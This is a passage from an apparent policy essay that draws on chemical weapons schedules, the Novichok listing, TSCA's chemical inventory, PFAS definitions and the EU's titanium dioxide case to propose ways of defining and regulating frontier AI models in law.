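Under the convention, a chemical is toxic if it can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living things. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any toxic chemical is a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Chlorine held to treat water would therefore become a weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks could justify holding a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but not a truckload.

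Three schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives examples of each. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and poisons such as ricin, which have few peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and water-based ink. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

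Outside Schedule 1, a site's duties depend on how much it handles in a year. The British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives these quantities:

| Chemical | Declare the site above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
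| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in total | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A factory that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink must therefore declare its site, but it does not face routine inspections. If it uses 12 tonnes, inspectors can come with 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. For Schedule 2, the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* applies the thresholds to each of the previous three years and to the next one, so a factory can't avoid these rules by cutting production for a year.

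The last two rows cover unlisted chemicals. A plant that makes pesticides in bulk might be able to make nerve agents too, so the OPCW wants to know where such plants are. Governments have declared thousands of them.

### Salisbury and the unlisted agent

On 4 March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed. In June a second exposure in nearby Amesbury led to a death. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not in any schedule, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

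The attack was still illegal under the convention. The chemical was toxic and had been used to cause harm, so it met the general definition of a chemical weapon, whether or not a schedule listed it.

The gap in the list mattered for inspections. Because a Novichok contains phosphorus and fluorine, before the list changed a factory would have had to declare one as an unlisted organic chemical only if its output exceeded 30 tonnes a year. That is 30 times the total amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that a country may hold. When member states listed the agents, The Wire quoted the toxicologist Alastair Hay as saying that the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals".

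An outdated schedule therefore makes violations harder to find but does not weaken the ban itself. California's SB 53 has no such backup if its compute threshold becomes outdated.

### Changing the schedules

An ordinary amendment to the convention is very hard to pass. A third of the members must support holding a conference to consider it, and a single vote against it there is enough to defeat it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The schedules have a simpler procedure, set out in the treaty's *Article XV*:

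- Any member state can propose a change, and the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
- The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend that members adopt or reject it.
- Members then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
- If any member objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session.
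- An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members.

Unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons, one objection can delay a change but can't block it, because the conference can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The convention also limits what members may list. The criteria for Schedule 1 include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon and whether its structure is close to that of one already listed (OPCW, 2019).

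On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. The Council recommended the change 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions and said the United States had developed some of them, according to AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019). The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows that another member objected to the outcome of the Council's discussion of Russia's proposals, and that Russia submitted a modified version after talks with the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The conference adopted both sets of additions by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

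The procedure produced an agreement even though the governments involved were accusing each other of developing the agents. But the agreement took almost 20 months from the first proposal, and even an uncontested change can take 360 days. That pace would be too slow for a compute threshold.

These were also the first additions since the treaty took effect in 1997. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published structures for Novichoks in 2008, but no member proposed listing them until after the attack. California's annual review of its AI definitions is better in this respect because it starts automatically.

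Like the American fentanyl rule, the new entries cover families of molecules. They include versions with carbon chains of up to ten atoms, so a chemist can't escape the list by lengthening a chain slightly. National authorities still have to interpret the entries. Britain goes by molecular structure, so it requires a licence for close variants of Schedule 1 chemicals even if they have different numbers in the main chemical registry. It exempts some diagnostic kits and cancer treatments that contain tiny amounts of these chemicals. A country that relied on registry numbers alone would apply the same list more narrowly.

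### Advice without a vote

The OPCW's Director-General appoints the 25 experts on its Scientific Advisory Board for three-year terms, choosing from governments' nominees. Under the *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board reports on new science and can advise on a change to the schedules after a state has proposed it. It cannot propose a change itself or decide whether to list a chemical. If its members disagree, its report includes the minority's views.

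The board has less power than the EU's scientific panel on AI, which can make officials consider a particular model. The board's membership rules are also looser, as members may work for chemical companies or defence organisations, though they must disclose anything that could affect their impartiality. This seems a reasonable trade-off, since the board only advises and needs people who know how manufacturers make these chemicals.

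The board's main weakness was a lack of evidence. In its report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, it said it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. It could not order governments to reveal what they knew. An AI panel, however good its members, would have the same difficulty with a model that a developer had kept secret.

### New chemicals and unfamiliar models

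The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) treats a chemical substance as "new" if it is not on an inventory kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), regardless of how dangerous it is. The inventory lists substances that companies make, process or import in the United States. A company that wants to manufacture a new substance must normally notify EPA at least 90 days in advance, and EPA reviews the risks. Once production starts, EPA can add the substance to the inventory.

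*Legal Considerations* suggests that a statute could similarly define frontier models by whether regulators already understand them. Officials could then deal with unknown dangers separately from familiar ones, and the category would keep up with technical progress without anyone revising a numerical threshold. The paper concedes that such a definition may be hard to apply. The law would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or a regulator with a set procedure for classifying models.

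TSCA shows the difficulty of relying on a proxy, because it counted a chemical as "existing" if somebody was already selling it, whether or not regulators understood it. EPA's first inventory included about 62,000 of these substances without a review of their safety. Asbestos was one of them, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of EPA's attempt to ban it. The law also gave companies a reason to keep using older chemicals, which got less scrutiny than safer replacements might.

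An inventory of AI models would therefore need a stricter rule for entry. A model could join after undergoing a specified set of tests, rather than by being on sale. The entry should expire after a year or so even if the model had not changed, since people find new uses for old models. Developers would also need to know when an updated model counted as new. The European Commission's one-third rule for modified models would be too lenient for this purpose.

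Even a well-kept inventory would show only whether a model was familiar, and regulators might know that a familiar model could help someone make a biological weapon. This kind of definition therefore suits duties to notify the government and allow testing. Duties to guard a model's weights or restrict its use should depend on what the tests find.

### Two definitions of PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals with strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. Manufacturers use them to make products resist water, oil and stains. Some PFAS are toxic and last a very long time in the environment, so regulators increasingly want to control the whole group. To do that, they need a definition of PFAS, and chemists have written several.

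The OECD's 2021 definition of PFAS covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated methyl or methylene carbon atom, apart from a few exceptions. Such an atom has at least two fluorine atoms attached and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. EPA's 2023 rule, *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements for Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, requires companies to report PFAS they have made or imported since 2011. Its narrower definition covers only substances that contain at least one of three structures, each with at least two fluorinated carbon atoms.

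PFOA, a toxic chemical once commonly used to make non-stick coatings, has seven fluorinated carbon atoms in a row and meets both the OECD and EPA definitions of a PFAS. Trifluoroacetic acid, which is extremely persistent, has only one, so it is a PFAS under the OECD definition but not under EPA's. The same is true of fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac.

Commenters asked EPA to adopt the OECD's definition of PFAS. EPA preferred one that it thought better suited to its duties under TSCA, according to AgencyIQ's *The EPA has a new, enforceable definition for PFAS*. But EPA widened its proposed definition before finalizing the rule, raising the number of known TSCA substances covered from 1,364 to 1,462, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2023).

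A further dispute began after the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the standard names for chemicals, started a project on PFAS terminology in 2024. In *Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs* (2025), Sigmund, Venier and colleagues feared that some people wanted IUPAC to endorse a narrower definition for political or economic reasons. They worried that this definition might leave out fluorinated gases, trifluoroacetic acid or polymers, and that regulators would then adopt weaker rules while the EU was considering a broad ban on PFAS. Nearly 300 people from more than 40 countries had signed in support by mid-July, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists concerned over alternative PFAS definitions* (2025).

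Members of the IUPAC group and others replied that October in *Comment on "Scientists' Statement on the Chemical Definition of PFASs"* (Wallington, Metrangolo and colleagues, 2025). They said that the group had reached no conclusions and might even add substances that the OECD leaves out. They said they knew of no undue influence, and added that outside experts would review any recommendation and the public would have four months to comment.

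Both sides disclosed interests that an opponent could question. Five of the original statement's 20 authors had been paid expert witnesses. Three of the 12 who replied had research contracts on PFAS or related substances, and one of them had also been a paid witness. These disclosures show that moving a definition to a scientific body will not remove outside interests when a large industry depends on the answer, though they do not show that anyone argued in bad faith.

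Sigmund and colleagues make a good case for keeping the chemical definition separate from the scope of a law. Canada starts from the OECD's definition but leaves fluoropolymers out of its current action. The proposed EU restriction starts from the same definition and gives some medical uses extra time. In both cases, people can see the exceptions and ask why the government made them. If the definition itself had excluded those substances, the government would not have had to defend the choice.

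Their argument also means that a narrower IUPAC definition would not force any government to regulate less. But legislators often copy a respected definition without examining it, so it is reasonable to worry that a narrower one would weaken regulation.

EPA has since tried to reduce the burden of its rule without changing the three structures that define PFAS. In November 2025 it proposed exempting imported articles, impurities and mixtures with no more than 0.1% PFAS, among other things. AI legislators could likewise define general-purpose models by what they can do and exempt small developers or research models in a separate clause. If the exemption proved too generous, they could narrow it without reopening the argument about which models are general-purpose.

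### Titanium dioxide in court

The EU sorts substances that may cause cancer into legal categories. A dispute over how to classify titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, medicines and toys, lasted nine years. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying it as a "presumed" human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017 an expert committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended the weaker category of "suspected" carcinogen. The European Commission accepted that advice in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than ten micrometres. Several companies that made or used the pigment challenged the decision.

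The case depended on how the committee had interpreted a study of inhaled particles. The committee had to work out how much space the dust took up in the lungs, because overloaded lungs can develop tumours that are only weak evidence that the material itself causes cancer. It used the density of single particles, but titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the clumps are less dense. If a clump is half as dense as a single particle, the same weight of dust fills twice the volume. The committee could therefore have underestimated the overload.

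The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The Court of Justice also said that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide* describes this as a limit on "positive review". Judges may find a serious error in a technical assessment but may not supply the correct answer themselves.

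This division of work is sensible for AI too. Suppose the Commission designated a model because of its score on a hacking exercise, and the developer proved that the testers had ignored a fault in the simulated network. A court could annul the designation without deciding what the model should have scored, and the Commission could repeat the exercise. The division is hard to keep in practice, because judges may need to understand the right method to see what went wrong. Delay is a bigger problem. The companies sued in 2020 and got a final answer five years later. Few people would still be using an AI model after that long, so a ruling would mostly help developers of later models, by correcting the regulator's method.

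The General Court had also found that the Commission misapplied the legal requirement that a substance have an "intrinsic" property that causes cancer. The Court of Justice did not need to examine this point and left it open. A similar question could arise over AI, because a model may be able to attack a computer network only when somebody connects it to the right software. Whether that ability belongs to the model or to the whole system is partly a legal question, and legislators should answer it in the statute before a court has to.

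### A general duty alongside a threshold

The part of chemical weapons law most worth copying is its use of a broad clause alongside a revisable list. In California, for example, a broad clause could require any AI developer to report a catastrophic incident, regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. The threshold of 10^26 operations would then determine only which developers had to publish routine documents. Officials would also learn from the incident reports when to change the threshold.

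A broad clause is less predictable than a numerical threshold, so it should trigger only duties that arise rarely and in serious cases. A company can usually recognise a catastrophe without a calculation. SB 1047's performance clause would have used an uncertain comparison between models to trigger all of the bill's duties, including the routine ones.

The chemical treaty's broad clause would not work for AI as written, because it depends on purpose and quantity. Nobody needs a tonne of sarin to test gas masks, so an inspector who finds a tonne has good evidence of an illegal purpose. An AI developer nearly always has a lawful purpose, and a criminal needs only one copy of the model. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have to depend on what a model could do, what safeguards it had and what the developer knew or should have tested. Judges would have more to decide than under the treaty,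 and might well disagree with each other.

An OPCW inspector can compare a sample with a listed molecule, but nobody can determine a model's abilities by examining its weights. The treaty's rules on reporting quantities would be easier to adapt to AI, because training a large model takes chips, electricity and buildings that are difficult to hide. A law could require a short declaration from anyone who uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and independent testing above 10^26. The treaty has a similar tenfold gap between the quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical that must be declared and the quantity that makes a site subject to inspection.

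Governments could go further and copy the treaty's treatment of unlisted chemicals. Operators of very large data centres would declare how much computing each major customer used, even if no customer claimed to be training a frontier model. Officials could use the declarations to decide where to look for models that the legal definition had missed, but not to tell which models were dangerous. Customers would want their figures kept confidential.
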